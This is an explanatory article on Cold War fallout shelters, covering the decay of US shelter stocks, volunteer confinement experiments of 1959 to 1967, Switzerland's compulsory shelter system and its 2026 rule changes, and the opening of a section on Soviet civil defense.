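Federal stocking ended between 1969 and 1971. In 1976 officials concluded that the cereal rations had probably gone rancid and that communities could discard them. The oldest rations were then about 14 years old, nearly three times their planned minimum shelf life. A year later Staats described most of the food as rancid but still edible. Military veterinarians who inspected some shelters in fiscal 1975 had also found it safe to eat but poor-tasting. Some communities had donated their supplies overseas.

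Missing supplies were a bigger problem than stale ones. A shelter at the former Boston Naval Shipyard was supposed to have supplies for more than 24,000 people, but auditors found none. Boston's civil defense director said the Navy had not told him when they were removed. Some water barrels in other shelters were empty, which mattered more than rancid crackers because a healthy adult can survive two weeks without food but not without water. Some medicines had lost their strength. A few medical kits still contained phenobarbital, a sedative controlled under a 1970 law, although officials had told local directors to dispose of it to prevent theft.

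The communities now owned the supplies, but many were in buildings they did not own. Local civil defense directors were supposed to inspect them. The directors in eight Massachusetts communities had promised to do so in fiscal 1976, but five told the auditors that they did not routinely inspect shelters. The federal agency did not know how many shelters still had stocks, and it planned to end the veterinarians' inspections too.

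Radiation meters fared much better, even though they need fresh batteries and regular calibration and are hardly easier to look after than canned crackers. The crackers had no maintenance budget, but the federal government paid the full cost of inspecting, maintaining and calibrating the meters. When it sampled meters around the country in fiscal 1974 and 1975, it rated their overall condition excellent.

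Replacing the food would have been affordable. If food made up the same share of the $122 million as it did of the first year's supply budget, the original food cost about $58 million. Replacing it every five years would have cost about $12 million a year at the original prices, before transport and labor, or about a sixth of the 1970 civil defense budget. But nearly half the identified spaces had never been stocked, so officials would have had to choose between replacing old food and supplying those spaces.

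### What the spaces were still worth

GAO concluded in 1971 that the Office of Civil Defense had created "a substantial lifesaving capability". The Pentagon estimated that in a large attack in 1975, existing shelters would save 18 million to 30 million of the 104 million Americans who would otherwise die. One Pentagon study put the cost at about $25 per life saved. In 1977, officials still expected the shelters to save 30 million of the 125 million people who would otherwise die in an all-out attack.

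The officials had a good case even though the food was stale, because a building's walls block most of the radiation. In another calculation that GAO cited, 46 percent of the people who survived the direct effects of an attack would survive the fallout without shelters, compared with 97 percent in spaces with a protection factor of 40.

But people had to find the shelters first, and when Staats reported, only 22 percent of the identified buildings in California and about a third of those in Massachusetts and New York had signs. Officials had also decided not to hand out local shelter plans in peacetime, because people lost them.

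In 1971, GAO mainly criticized the program for treating every place as equally likely to need shelter. It wanted officials to concentrate on the areas at greatest risk from fallout and to stock the best space available, even if it fell below the standard. A protection factor of 20, it argued, would still keep 93 percent alive. The Office of Civil Defense replied that winds could carry fallout anywhere. It agreed that stocking shelters below the standard might be desirable, but said it lacked the funds.

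### From crisis stocking to the Brooklyn Bridge

By 1977 officials expected communities to mark and stock their shelters during a crisis, using food from grocery stores or whatever people brought with them. If an attack came without a preceding crisis, people were still supposed to go to the nearest shelter, even though there would be no time to stock it. Staats called this inconsistent, and found that almost none of the communities his auditors visited had prepared to stock shelters in a crisis.

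Officials were also turning to evacuation, which would have moved people away from the stocked shelters. They estimated that 134 million people might have to leave high-risk areas. The areas receiving them had about 50 million residents and only about 50 million shelter spaces.

FEMA took over civil defense in 1979. Its *Guidance for development of an emergency fallout shelter stocking plan* (1983) reissued the stocking instructions and proposed storing food for seven days, half the original period. FEMA asked Congress for $1.1 million for stocking in fiscal 1983 and $0.6 million in 1984, but received nothing either time. GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984) found that shelter signs and stocks had deteriorated and were "of little use". The federal government had marked no buildings since 1973, and FEMA estimated that a tenth of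 the remaining signs disappeared or deteriorated each year. At that rate, about a third of the 1973 signs would have been left.

FEMA's *Protection in the Nuclear Age* (1985) still explained how to live in a fallout shelter, but by then the agency was concentrating on preparing for many kinds of disaster. In 1994 Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act, the 1950 law behind the shelter program, and moved parts of it into general disaster law. The federal government does not appear to have organized a final clearance of the old supplies, so they could stay in the shelters until someone needed the space.

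On March 15, 2006, workers inspecting the Brooklyn Bridge found one of these caches in a masonry room under the main entrance ramp in Lower Manhattan. Museum of the City of New York's *Civil Defense During the Cold War* lists water drums, medical supplies, paper blankets and an estimated 352,000 crackers. The barrels were dated 1957 and 1962, so some predated Kennedy's program. A carpentry supervisor quoted in CBS News' *Cold War 'Time Capsule' Found In NYC* said city staff had been in the room before but probably hadn't realized what was there. The city's transportation commissioner, Iris Weinshall, said a cracker tasted like cardboard, with "a nasty backbite" that lasted for hours. According to History News Network's *350,000 Old Crackers Evoke New York City's Era of H-Bomb Fears*, city officials could not explain how the supplies got there or whom they were for.

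## Experiments on living in shelters

Between 1959 and 1967, American researchers put volunteers into simulated shelters to see how they would cope with up to two weeks of confinement. Most finished in reasonable health. But the researchers usually kept the air cool, and the volunteers knew their homes were still standing.

### From a family of five to a hundred sailors

In 1959 a couple with three small children spent 14 days in a basement room at Princeton University, with about 14 square feet each. Vernon (1959), in *Project Hideaway*, reported that they came out in good spirits and that all but the middle child had lost a couple of pounds. That child, aged three, ate more than usual, withdrew for a while and wet his bed. He recovered after one dose of a tranquilizer. Both parents had dizzy spells, some incapacitating, though never at the same time. Vernon suspected that a combination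 of heat, dim light, tension and gas from the garbage caused them.

The American Institute for Research, in Pittsburgh, then tried larger groups. *Psychological and Social Adjustment in a Simulated Shelter* (1960) describes four groups of 30 people, aged 7 to 72, in a room about 20 feet by 12. Three groups stayed for a week and one for two weeks. Each person had 8 square feet, less than half the area of a single bed, and about 2,000 calories of food a day. Headaches were the most common complaint, and 38 of the 120 people reported coughs or colds.

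In early 1962 the Navy tested a real blast shelter, a reinforced steel hut buried at its medical center in Bethesda, Maryland. A hundred sailors lived in it for two days, and then a hundred for two weeks. They had about 12 square feet each and shared 50 bunks in shifts. They received about 1,800 calories a day, mostly crackers and soup. In *Studies of the Bureau of Yards and Docks Protective Shelter*, Ramskill, Bogardus and colleagues (1962) judged from the men's weight loss that this was barely enough, but reported no major difficulties, although the diesel generator performed poorly.

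The sailors were healthy men whom doctors and psychologists had screened. The University of Georgia tested a more ordinary mix of men, women and children, and gave them the government's shelter rations. The table shows five of its first six tests, as reported in *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia* (Hammes, 1964). In the first three, the researchers asked people to eat and drink as little as they could.

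| Test | Length | People | Space each | Calories a day | Water a day | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | 4 days | 30 | 8 sq ft | 315 | 1.3 quarts | 8 |
| February 1963 | 2 weeks | 30 | 8 sq ft | 787 | 1.4 quarts | 5 |
| April 1963 | 2 weeks | 30 | 8 sq ft | 814 | 1.0 quart | 2 |
| February 1964 | 2 weeks | 30 | 8 sq ft | 808 | 1.0 quart | 8 |
| July 1964 | 50 hours | 300 | 10 sq ft | 514 | 1.0 quart | 0 |

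The remaining test put children aged 7 to 12 in a shelter with two adults for a week, with 6 square feet each. In the two-week tests, people had no blankets, bunks or washing water. In the last of these, they slept on a concrete floor covered only with thin corrugated fiberboard. Even so, their ability to notice faint sights and sounds did not decline.

In the weekend test with 300 people, the main discomforts were the sleeping conditions, the chemical toilets and having nowhere to wash. The linings of some fiberboard toilets burst. The main medical complaints were headaches and nausea. Nausea was most common among children who would not eat the crackers.

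The university ran four more tests in 1965 and 1966. The final report, also called *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia* (Hammes and Ahearn, 1966), summarized them. The largest test held about 500 people, the youngest nine months old, for a weekend. A group of 307 stayed for a week, and none of the university's groups larger than 30 stayed longer.

Hammes went too far in concluding that two weeks of austere confinement had no harmful psychological or social effects. In the three two-week tests, 15 of the 90 people left early, so the people who coped worst were missing from the group that finished. The eight who left in February 1964 did so because of physical ailments or because they could not adjust.

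### Heat, air and water

Overheating could make a shelter unbearable faster than anything else. At Princeton, the exhaust opening was so close to the air intake that the family's hand-cranked ventilator drew the stale air back in. Although the family was only sitting in the small, insulated room, the temperature rose from 70 to 89°F in less than half a day. Vernon's team moved the exhaust and supplied air at 50°F from an air conditioner, which kept the room at about 78°F.

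A rough calculation shows why. If no heat escapes through the walls, ventilation air warms up by

ΔT = q / (1.08 × V)

where ΔT is in degrees Fahrenheit, q is the heat each person adds directly to the air, in BTU per hour, and V is the airflow per person in cubic feet per minute. Vernon put a seated person's total heat output at about 400 BTU per hour. At 80°F, the same person adds about four pounds of water to the air each day, and evaporating that water uses about 175 of the 400. The other 225 warm the air.

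The Navy shelter's main blower could supply up to 6 cubic feet of air per minute for each of 100 men, and at that rate the air would have warmed by about 35°F. In winter, when the outside air was between 12 and 55°F, the crew kept the shelter between 70 and 80°F without a heater by adjusting the airflow. With outside air at 80°F, the same rise would bring the shelter to 115°F. The soil would absorb some of the heat, and people would sweat more, so the air would become damp before it became that hot. Sweat evaporates poorly in damp air, so the summer trial that the Navy planned next was a much harder test of the design.

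The Pittsburgh researchers measured effective temperature, which combines heat and humidity. In a weekend pilot test with 27 people, the effective temperature approached 85°F, the official limit for shelters. The men took off their shirts, activity dropped sharply, and several people said they could not have stood it for more than a few days. The researchers kept the main trials cooler, but thought that another two or three degrees would have made some people in the warmer groups ask to leave. They concluded that in a hotter shelter many people might reach their physical limits before the group broke down socially.

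Carbon dioxide builds up even faster when the ventilation stops. In 1963, 34 reserve officers in the Navy shelter calculated that they could seal it for 15 hours before the gas passed 3 percent of the air. With the 100 people it was built for, the limit would have been about five hours. The Greenbrier, with far more room per person, had enough air for 72 hours.

The government stocked a quart of water a day for each person, which left little margin in warm air. Navy men who could drink as much as they wanted averaged 1.8 quarts a day in a cool shelter. The four pounds of moisture in Vernon's estimate also come to almost two quarts, not counting urine. The Georgia tests showed that healthy people could manage for two weeks on a quart a day at comfortable temperatures, but provided no evidence that they could do so in a hot basement.

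Crowding mattered less than planners had feared. The Pittsburgh groups ranked it fourth among 21 discomforts, with lack of water first and heat and humidity second. Of 105 people who later named their worst memory of the shelter, only one chose crowding. Many had felt shut in at first, but usually for less than an hour. For the last 20 hours of the two-week trial, the researchers increased the group to 41 people, with less than 6 square feet each, and it still functioned. Sleep was the harder problem. Older people wanted quiet while teenagers talked and sang, which caused quarrels in several groups. Many also slept badly in a five-day German test, where each man had about 5.5 square feet and only a third had bunks.

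### What a trained leader changed

Two of the Pittsburgh groups had a professional civil defense instructor as leader, and the other two had to find their own leaders. The researchers kept one group of each kind cool. Of the remaining two, the group with an instructor received warmer air for the first of its two weeks, and the group without one received it for its whole one-week stay.

The warm group without an appointed leader had the worst crisis. A 35-year-old unemployed youth director, whom the researchers call Mr. Block, took charge and soon lost the others' confidence. He barely slept for three nights. After a simulated broadcast described radiation sickness, he rushed to the emergency telephone to report that he had it. He kept a large screwdriver in his bunk, and an older woman pushed notes under the door begging the researchers to remove him for the children's safety. They removed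 him on the sixth day. He told the researchers he thought they had been irradiating him through the observation windows. He recovered within hours.

The groups with trained leaders had no comparable trouble. Their leaders explained decisions by citing civil defense advice or rules the group had already agreed on, whereas the improvised leaders were more often drawn into personal disputes. Scores on a civil defense test rose by about 8 points in the groups with trained leaders, compared with about 1 point in the other groups.

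On a seven-point scale of how much people wanted to leave, the typical rating in Block's group reached 3.6 on the last day. In the warm group with a trained leader, it was 1.9 at the end of the first week. The comparison is imperfect because the led group entered later in the year, when people were more used to heat, and because people in every group grew restless just before release.

One man who took part in both groups had higher status and closer friendships in the first, but said he would much rather face the aftermath of a real attack with the second. His opinion is unusually good evidence because he had enjoyed the first group more.

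The evidence that trained leaders reduced departures is weaker. In Georgia's two-week tests, 7 of 60 people left the groups with trained managers, and 8 of 30 left the group without one. If leadership made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, and even that figure assumes that people decided independently. Eight people also left the four-day test in December 1962, which had a trained manager.

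People without a trained leader could still organize themselves. The later Georgia groups ran their shelters with only a handbook. The reserve officers had no appointed commander, but they used their ranks to set up a working organization within two hours. Their naval training helped, and a subway crowd would have no ranks to organize by.

### Volunteers who could go home

Nobody in these trials had lost a relative or a home. Most people knew how long they would stay, could leave at any time and had passed some kind of health check. The Princeton family received $500, and Vernon's team listened through a hidden microphone in case anything went wrong.

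Vernon thought that real danger would make people more willing to stay. He was probably right that fewer would leave, since few parents would take a child out into heavy fallout. But in a real shelter Block would have remained inside, frightened and armed with a screwdriver, and the others would have had to restrain him. The people who left the Georgia tests would have become patients for the rest to look after.

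Knowing the end date also affected behavior. In all four Pittsburgh groups, people became quiet and withdrawn just after the midpoint, then tense and irritable in the last day or so. The midpoint came several days later in the two-week trial than in the others, so people seem to have been responding to the time left as well as the time passed. A known end date made supplies easier to ration, and every group finished with food left over. Some people hid fevers for fear of being sent home, and one woman stayed even after hearing that a close relative was critically ill. Such determination is easier to sustain for a fixed number of days.

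*U.S. Navy Fallout and Blast Shelter* (Ross and Williams, 1965) describes a trial meant to make participants less certain about when they could leave. In May 1963, reserve officers came to Bethesda for a two-week seminar. During a tour of the shelter, the organizers asked them to begin a stay there immediately, without saying how long it would last, and they agreed. To estimate when they could leave, the officers had to measure a radioactive source outside, which staff adjusted to imitate decaying fallout. The trial lasted four and a half days, and the main discomfort was cold, with temperatures between 60 and 70°F. The officers still knew that they could withdraw and that their duty would end within two weeks.

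### Adding something to fear

The Pittsburgh researchers, whose organization was by then called the American Institutes for Research, next staged emergencies. *An Experimental Analysis of Selected Problems of Large-Shelter Management* (Hale, Meagley and colleagues, 1966) describes four 24-hour tests with about 30 people each. The researchers arranged power failures, a fire threat, missing supplies and the threat of looters, and planted actors as leaders and agitators. Participants had come to expect such tricks from psychologists, and their reactions revealed little once they suspected an actor. The tests still showed that groups worked best under a competent, authoritarian leader, but would follow his orders even when they contradicted outside instructions or put the group at risk.

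The same team also put six of its own staff in a steel tank 20 feet under a lake for 24 hours. The occupants, who could not just walk out, were more anxious than those in earlier trials and watched their air readings more closely than earlier groups had watched their radiation meters.

*Two Simulation Techniques for Fallout Shelter Research* (Meagley, Smith and Dueker, 1967) then compared the tank with an ordinary room that used a different kind of threat. Groups of eight volunteers went into the tank. Groups of 19 stayed in the room, where each person could earn $50 but would receive only $25 after a simulated serious injury or $10 after a simulated death. The people in the room smelled a fake gas leak and had to ration water. The researchers also separated some families at the entrance and told those inside that the other group needed food.

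The people in the room worked hard at survival tasks, while those in the underwater tank were tenser and consulted their instructions more but did less. Meagley and colleagues explained that the tank's occupants faced a terrible but very unlikely loss and trusted the divers to protect them, while those in the room faced a small loss that was likely unless they acted. People in a real shelter might behave either way, depending on how much they trusted the building and the authorities. In both settings, a single folded sheet of instructions helped untrained groups more than a 200-page manual did.

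### What a longer test would need

All these trials lasted two weeks or less, and many of their results would not hold for months. The Georgia groups lived on about 800 calories a day. An adult who needs 2,000 would lose about five pounds of body fat in two weeks on that diet. Over six months the loss would be about 60 pounds, if the person's needs did not change, and many people would starve before then. A longer trial would have to provide a full diet and check for vitamin deficiencies, which would not show up in two weeks.

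It would also have to rely on its own machinery. The Navy's generator performed poorly in 1962 and was out of order again in 1963, but the shelter could draw on the city's electricity. Over a year, the occupants would need spare parts and someone who could install them. Waste would also accumulate. The Princeton family filled two 22-gallon containers in 14 days and had enough left over to fill a third. At that rate, a family of five would produce more than 1,700 gallons in a year.

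Researchers could keep people with colds out of a two-week trial, but in a group of several hundred over a year, some people would develop serious diseases, become pregnant or run out of medicines. Leaders could fall ill or lose the group's trust, so the trial should include planned changes of leadership. Researchers should also withhold the end date from participants. They should keep the group together afterward for some of the work of rebuilding, because Hale and colleagues doubted that cooperation would last once people left the shelter.

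Most of all, a new experiment would need several groups under each set of conditions, because one person like Mr. Block could change the result for all 30 people in the room. The Pittsburgh researchers had only one group for each combination of heat and leadership, and they acknowledged that their results were closer to case studies than to a controlled experiment.

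## Switzerland's shelter place for every resident

Swiss building owners must build and maintain shelters, whereas American shelter supplies decayed because nobody had to replace them. Swiss law has required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s, and the country now has about as many shelter places as residents. Most are in small concrete rooms under houses and apartment blocks. The largest shelter, a motorway tunnel in Lucerne with room for 20,000 people, failed its only full test.

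### Build a shelter or pay

On May 24, 1959, 62.3 percent of Swiss voters, then all men, approved a civil defense clause in the constitution. *Shelters*, Auf der Maur's essay for the Swiss National Museum, links the vote to the bombing of cities in the Second World War and the spread of nuclear weapons. A 1962 law set up local civil defense organizations. A law of October 1963 introduced a duty to build shelters and required municipalities to build public ones in busy areas and where private shelters were impractical. In 1971 the government adopted the goal of a shelter place for every resident. According to NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*, officials thought a neutral country would probably escape a direct nuclear hit but would be exposed to fallout from its neighbors.

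According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), anyone who puts up a residential building in a municipality with too few shelter places must include a shelter, equip it and maintain it. This duty normally starts at 38 rooms, so most people who build an ordinary house now pay a contribution instead. They pay CHF 1,400 for each missing place, and the cantons use the money for public shelters and renovations.

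Owners can use the shelter as a wine cellar, workshop, playroom or archive, as long as they don't alter the concrete shell, the blast doors or the ventilation. They must be able to clear it out and make it ready within five days. Inspectors visit at least once every ten years.

According to *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (de Thier, 2026), Switzerland has around 370,000 shelters, about 5,000 of them public, for more than nine million people. That is an average of about 24 places per shelter. Some inner cities and outlying areas still have too few places.

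### What a shelter has to withstand

Switzerland's federal building standard for compulsory shelters, the Bundesamt für Zivilschutz's *Technische Weisungen für den Pflicht-Schutzraumbau* (1984), required them to withstand an overpressure of 1 bar, or 14.5 psi. A one-megaton surface burst produces that overpressure about 2.6 kilometers away. The standard treats 0.1 bar as roughly the lowest overpressure that endangers people in the open, and by the usual approximation for blast, the same explosion produces it about 8.5 kilometers away. The shelter therefore reduces the area in which blast would kill or injure people to about a tenth, though the standard warns that no protection is absolute.

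The shelter is a reinforced concrete box, normally in the basement, with an armored door and an escape tube or hatch in case the building collapses onto the entrance. The escape route doubles as the air intake. A blower draws air in through a valve that shuts against blast, and the occupants can route the air through a filter against radioactive dust, gas and germs. If the power fails, they can turn the blower by hand. The blower keeps the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through gaps instead of in. Shelters for more than 50 people have an airlock and separate compartments, each with its own blower.

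Each person gets about one square meter of floor, almost the same as the 10 square feet of an American shelter space, but much better protection from radiation. Herzog (2022), in *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine*, reports that the shelters should cut radiation by a factor of 500, compared with the American minimum of 40. If two weeks outdoors would expose a person to 3,440 roentgens, a Swiss shelter would reduce that to about 7.

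Since 1987, the required equipment has been bunk beds and dry toilets. People are supposed to bring their own food and water, and the government advises them to keep a week's food and nine liters of water per person at home. The shelters therefore hold no official rations that could go stale, but a family that ignored the advice would arrive with little food or water.

### What the system cost

Nobody appears to have added up what the Swiss have spent on shelters since the 1960s, so the best substitute is the cost of replacing them. Rebuilding all the country's protective structures would cost more than CHF 12 billion (roughly $15 billion), according to a federal consultation document on Demokratis, a website that collects Swiss legislative proposals. That figure covers command posts and other official facilities as well as residents' shelters.

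VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the defense department's explanation of the latest rules, reports that engineers compared shelters with normal cellars and found an average extra cost of CHF 1,400 per place. At that price, nine million places would cost CHF 12.6 billion.

The price is low because the owner needs a basement anyway and pays extra only for thicker concrete, special doors and ventilation. A place costs about $1,700, roughly an eightieth of the cost of a bed at the Greenbrier (about $136,000 in 2025 dollars). Private owners paid for most of the shelters and presumably passed much of the cost on to tenants and buyers. Taxpayers contributed more to the large public shelters.

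### Five days to get ready

The 1984 standard assumed that an enemy would use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons with very little warning, which would make five days of preparation far too long. In March 1987 the federal government told the Nationalrat (1987), the lower house of parliament, that the authorities would therefore order people into the shelters as a precaution once the threat reached a certain level. The plan depended on warning signs before an attack, as the Greenbrier plan did, although Swiss residents had at most a half-hour walk to their shelter.

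An accident on November 1, 1986, had shown the weakness of this plan. Agricultural chemicals caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel, and a toxic cloud drifted over the city. Residents had to stay at home. Filtered shelters would have suited such an emergency well, but Auf der Maur writes that they weren't ready for use. In the Nationalrat's *Zivilschutz für den Katastrophenfall* (1987), a parliamentary group asked whether civil defense could respond at short notice at all. In *Zivilschutz und Umweltkatastrophen* (1987), Braunschweig went further and asked the government to shift the whole organization's focus from war toward preventing and managing environmental disasters.

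### The Sonnenberg exercise

Lucerne's biggest shelter, in the Sonnenberg motorway tunnel, needed far more preparation than a cellar. In the 1960s the old town and the left bank of the river had too few shelter places, and planners considered both areas vulnerable to rubble and large fires. The tunnel was about to be built under the Sonnenberg hill. According to the city government's report *Redimensionierung, Umnutzung und Rückbau der Grossschutzraumanlage „Sonnenbergtunnel“* (2005), an expert judged it ideal for 20,000 people because it would already have ventilation and a thick cover of rock.

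Swissinfo's *Lucerne says goodbye to the Cold War* puts the cost of the shelter at CHF 40 million, or CHF 2,000 per place. Because of federal and cantonal subsidies, the city's voters had to approve only CHF 5.9 million, less than CHF 300 per place. In June 1969, 53.8 percent voted in favor.

The shelter opened in 1976. Each of the two tunnel tubes, about 1.5 kilometers long, would have held 10,000 people in units of 64. Between the tubes was a seven-story cavern with an emergency hospital, a command post, a radio studio and room for 700 staff. Four concrete doors, each 1.5 meters thick and weighing 350 tonnes, could close the ends of the tubes. The designers wanted them to withstand a one-megaton explosion a kilometer away. A surface burst at that distance would produce an overpressure of about 125 psi, nearly nine times what an ordinary Swiss shelter has to withstand.

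In 1987 civil defense workers tested the conversion in an exercise called Ameise (Ant). They closed both tubes to traffic for a week and tried to set up 10,000 bunks in one of them. Swissinfo's *The forgotten underground world of Swiss bunkers* reports that the trolleys carrying the beds could hardly get through the narrow corridors. The crews apparently had no radio contact, so they ran up and down the tunnel to talk to one another. They completed only a quarter of the planned work. At that pace, one tube would have taken about four weeks.

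Closing the four doors took 24 hours. Officially they worked, but Zora Schelbert, who guides visitors through the site, has met many participants who say one door would not close properly. The Chernobyl reactor had exploded the year before, and people realized they would need the shelter much sooner than the crews could prepare it.

The city cut the official capacity to 17,000, though some later estimates go as low as 10,000. Neither figure dealt with the preparation time.

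In the 1990s the city found that the shelter needed about CHF 10 million of repairs, or less than CHF 600 for each of its 17,000 places, on top of CHF 250,000 a year for upkeep. Officials cited these costs when they reviewed the shelter's future. Instead of repairing it, the city gave up the tubes and turned the cavern into a shelter that 2,000 people could move into within 24 hours. It budgeted CHF 3.6 million for the conversion, or CHF 1,800 per place, about three times the cost per place of repairing the full shelter.

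This left Lucerne with 3,855 fewer shelter places than residents. A working group recommended that the city make up the difference by renewing old small shelters nearby and converting surplus civil defense facilities. The city expected to close the gap within five to ten years.

### Why the small shelters lasted

The tunnel was hard to test as a shelter because it was in daily use as a motorway. A full exercise meant diverting tens of thousands of vehicles a day, and Lucerne held only one in thirty years. By contrast, an inspector can check a cellar shelter in a short visit, and the owner only has to move a few boxes.

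The work of preparing small shelters is also easier to divide. At Sonnenberg, one organization had to move thousands of beds through the same corridors. Households can clear their own cellars at the same time, so doubling the number of small shelters doesn't double the time needed to prepare them.

A large shelter also exposes more people to a single fault. If every blast door has a 5 percent chance of jamming open, a tunnel tube with a door at each end has nearly a 10 percent chance of staying open, with 10,000 people inside. Among small shelters with one door each, 5 percent would stay open and the rest would be unaffected.

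Crowding would have added to these problems. The cavern was meant to hold 20,000 people and had cells for 16 to help keep order. Moritz Boschung of the civil protection office told Swissinfo that looking after that many people was "almost impossible". By 2006 the largest Swiss shelters held 2,000 to 3,000 people.

But very small shelters are inefficient too. Each needs its own door, blower and filter, and civil defense crews would have to keep track of hundreds of thousands of shelters. Officials now prefer purpose-built shelters of medium or larger size near people's homes.

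### Shelters on a public map

Switzerland is open about where its shelters for residents are. Kanton Luzern (2025), for example, publishes a map of the private and public buildings that contain active shelters. Revealing the location of the Greenbrier bunker would have defeated its purpose, because a single hit could have killed most of Congress. A Swiss shelter with two dozen places isn't worth a warhead, so an attacker gains little from knowing its address.

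To overwhelm every shelter, an attacker would have to cover all of Switzerland's built-up land, roughly 3,300 square kilometers. A one-megaton air burst produces 1 bar or more of overpressure over about 32 square kilometers, so the attack would take at least 100 such weapons, and many more in practice because settlements are scattered. The map would be more useful to ground troops, who could go from door to door.

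Openness makes shelters easier to maintain and test. Swiss voters could debate the program, inspectors could enter any shelter, and drills could run without the need to protect a cover story, which led the Greenbrier's staff to limit a drill to 16 hours. Many Swiss schoolchildren have spent a week learning about shelters, sometimes including a night in one.

Cantons and municipalities usually don't publish who would go where, because the lists change constantly and old versions could confuse people. They would announce the assignments when the security situation required it. Schelbert once asked which shelter was hers and never got a reply.

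### From near-abolition to new rules

In 2011 parliament moved to abolish the shelter duty. Two days after the vote, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and lawmakers reversed the decision. Daniel Jordi, deputy head of BABS, told NPR they had decided to keep the shelters as a national reserve.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived public interest in shelters. Within a week the federal government told the cantons to review their allocation plans. BABS's *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), a strategy for all protective structures, draws on the war. It expects people to use shelters only during acute danger, because Ukrainians have kept working between attacks. It also notes that 29 percent of Swiss residents commute to another municipality and 12 percent work elsewhere in their own, so many would be far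 from their assigned shelter when a missile came. BABS wants to add simple, unfiltered shelters near workplaces to protect against blast, fragments and debris. SEPOS's *The Security Policy Strategy of Switzerland 2026* (2025), a draft national strategy, includes a commitment to examine the idea.

The existing shelters are also aging. By 1984 owners had built more than 150,000 under the previous standard, about 40 percent of today's total. Their blowers and filters, unless replaced, are now over 40 years old, the age at which officials no longer trust them. An inspection can't establish whether they still work, because nobody can judge a sealed gas filter by looking at it, and a blower that runs for a few minutes may still fail to deliver enough air. So the count of nine million places overstates how many would work as designed.

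The problem is worst in the smallest shelters. Swissinfo reports that about 100,000 are in single homes and that manufacturers no longer make the ventilators these shelters use. An unpublished federal plan proposed giving up private shelters with fewer than seven places. BABS now says it won't abolish small shelters altogether. The cantons can decide case by case whether to renew one or move its users to a public shelter.

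The government approved new rules in October 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026:

| | Before | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each missing place | CHF 400 to 800 | CHF 1,400 |
| New homes with fewer than 38 rooms | Owners normally paid the fee | Authorities can order a shelter where places are short |
| Extensions and conversions that add living space | No duty to build or pay | Same duty as for new buildings |
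| Blowers, filters and equipment | No general replacement age | Replacement after 40 years |
| Public shelters without beds or toilets | Could remain unequipped | Must get both |

The homeowners' association wanted a fee of CHF 465 to 930, and some respondents objected to replacing parts that still looked sound. The cantons worried about the total bill. At the end of 2022 their fee funds held about CHF 880 million, about CHF 2,400 per shelter, which must also pay for new public shelters. Most cantons refused to cover a shortfall. VBS replied that everyone had known the shelters would age, yet many cantons had charged less than the maximum fee and some had spent the money on other things.

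The federal government is responsible for command posts and civil defense facilities, about 200 of which are to be modernized, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to modernise shelters amid global conflicts*. The work will cost CHF 220 million over 15 years, according to BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten*. The annual budget will rise from CHF 9 million to 12 million in 2027, 13 million in 2028 and 15 million from 2029, so spending will reach the total in 2041. In July 2026 the defense department was also considering returning disused military bunkers to service, according to Swissinfo's *Army considers bringing Switzerland's disused bunkers back into service* (2026).

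### The critics' case

Auf der Maur contrasts the shelters with the billions that other countries spend on free medical treatment. He quotes the writer Friedrich Dürrenmatt, who called the Swiss "antediluvian beings in expectation of the Flood". The cost is easier to defend than this comparison suggests, because CHF 12 billion over sixty years is CHF 200 million a year, about a fifth of 1 percent of what Switzerland now spends on health care. But nobody has yet used the shelters for a nuclear attack. In smaller emergencies, they took in people from an alpine region after storms cut the power in 1999, but weren't ready at Schweizerhalle.

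Critics also doubt that a short stay would help. Schelbert told Swissinfo that going underground for a few weeks after a nuclear disaster would be pointless because radiation lasts much longer. Some of it does, but fallout usually weakens enough within about two weeks for short trips outside. Sonnenberg had fuel for two weeks. BABS considers weeks underground technically possible but plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

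The sparse equipment is a more serious weakness. BABS expects people to use the toilets and showers in their own homes when they can. In heavy fallout, that could undo much of the shelter's benefit. If the outdoor rate was 1,000 roentgens per hour one hour after the explosion, and the house blocked four-fifths of the radiation, an hour upstairs seven hours after the explosion would add about 19 roentgens. That is nearly three times the dose from two weeks in the shelter.

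Silvia Berger Ziauddin, a historian at the University of Bern, told NPR that children in shelter lessons drew death and chaos on the surface and a warm, safe family below. Conditions on the surface would have depended on where the bombs fell. If Switzerland had received only fallout, its houses, waterworks and factories would still have been standing, and the shelters would have kept alive the people needed to run them. But the country depends on imports for energy, raw materials and many goods, and deliveries could have stopped if its neighbors were in ruins. Most residents would have started with a week's food at most.

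## Soviet civil defense and the dispute over its worth

The Soviet Union had a much larger civil defense organization than the United States. Unlike Switzerland, it never published how many people its shelters could hold, so American analysts had to estimate the number from Soviet manuals, photographs and interviews with emigrants. In the late 1970s, their estimates of the share of city dwellers with a blast shelter ranged from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds.

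### Leaders, workers, then everyone else

According to *Soviet Civil Defense* (Keating 1978), the Soviet civil defense organization began in 1932 as a network of local air defense units. By 1942 the units had more than 6 million members, who put out 90,000 fires during the war. The government renamed the organization USSR Civil Defense in 1961. In the early 1970s it came fully under the Defense Ministry, with General Aleksandr Altunin in charge.

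Soviet writings did not clearly rank the program's aims, so in *Soviet Civil Defense* (1976) the CIA inferred their order from what the Soviet Union had built. The CIA judged that protecting leaders came first, then the industries and workers needed in a war, then everyone else.

Leaders had bunkers beside their headquarters and others outside the cities, with their own communications. Goure (1978), in *Shelters in Soviet War Survival Strategy*, a University of Miami study for the Pentagon's civil defense agency, estimates that the hardest could withstand about 1,000 psi. Factories had shelters that could withstand 40 to 150 psi, usually with room for 150 to 300 people. Off-duty workers would stay outside the city, close enough to commute daily.

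Most other city dwellers would have to leave. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a plan that assigned each of them to an area on a collective farm, where farmers had lists of the people they would take in. Evacuees without fallout protection would dig simple shelters.

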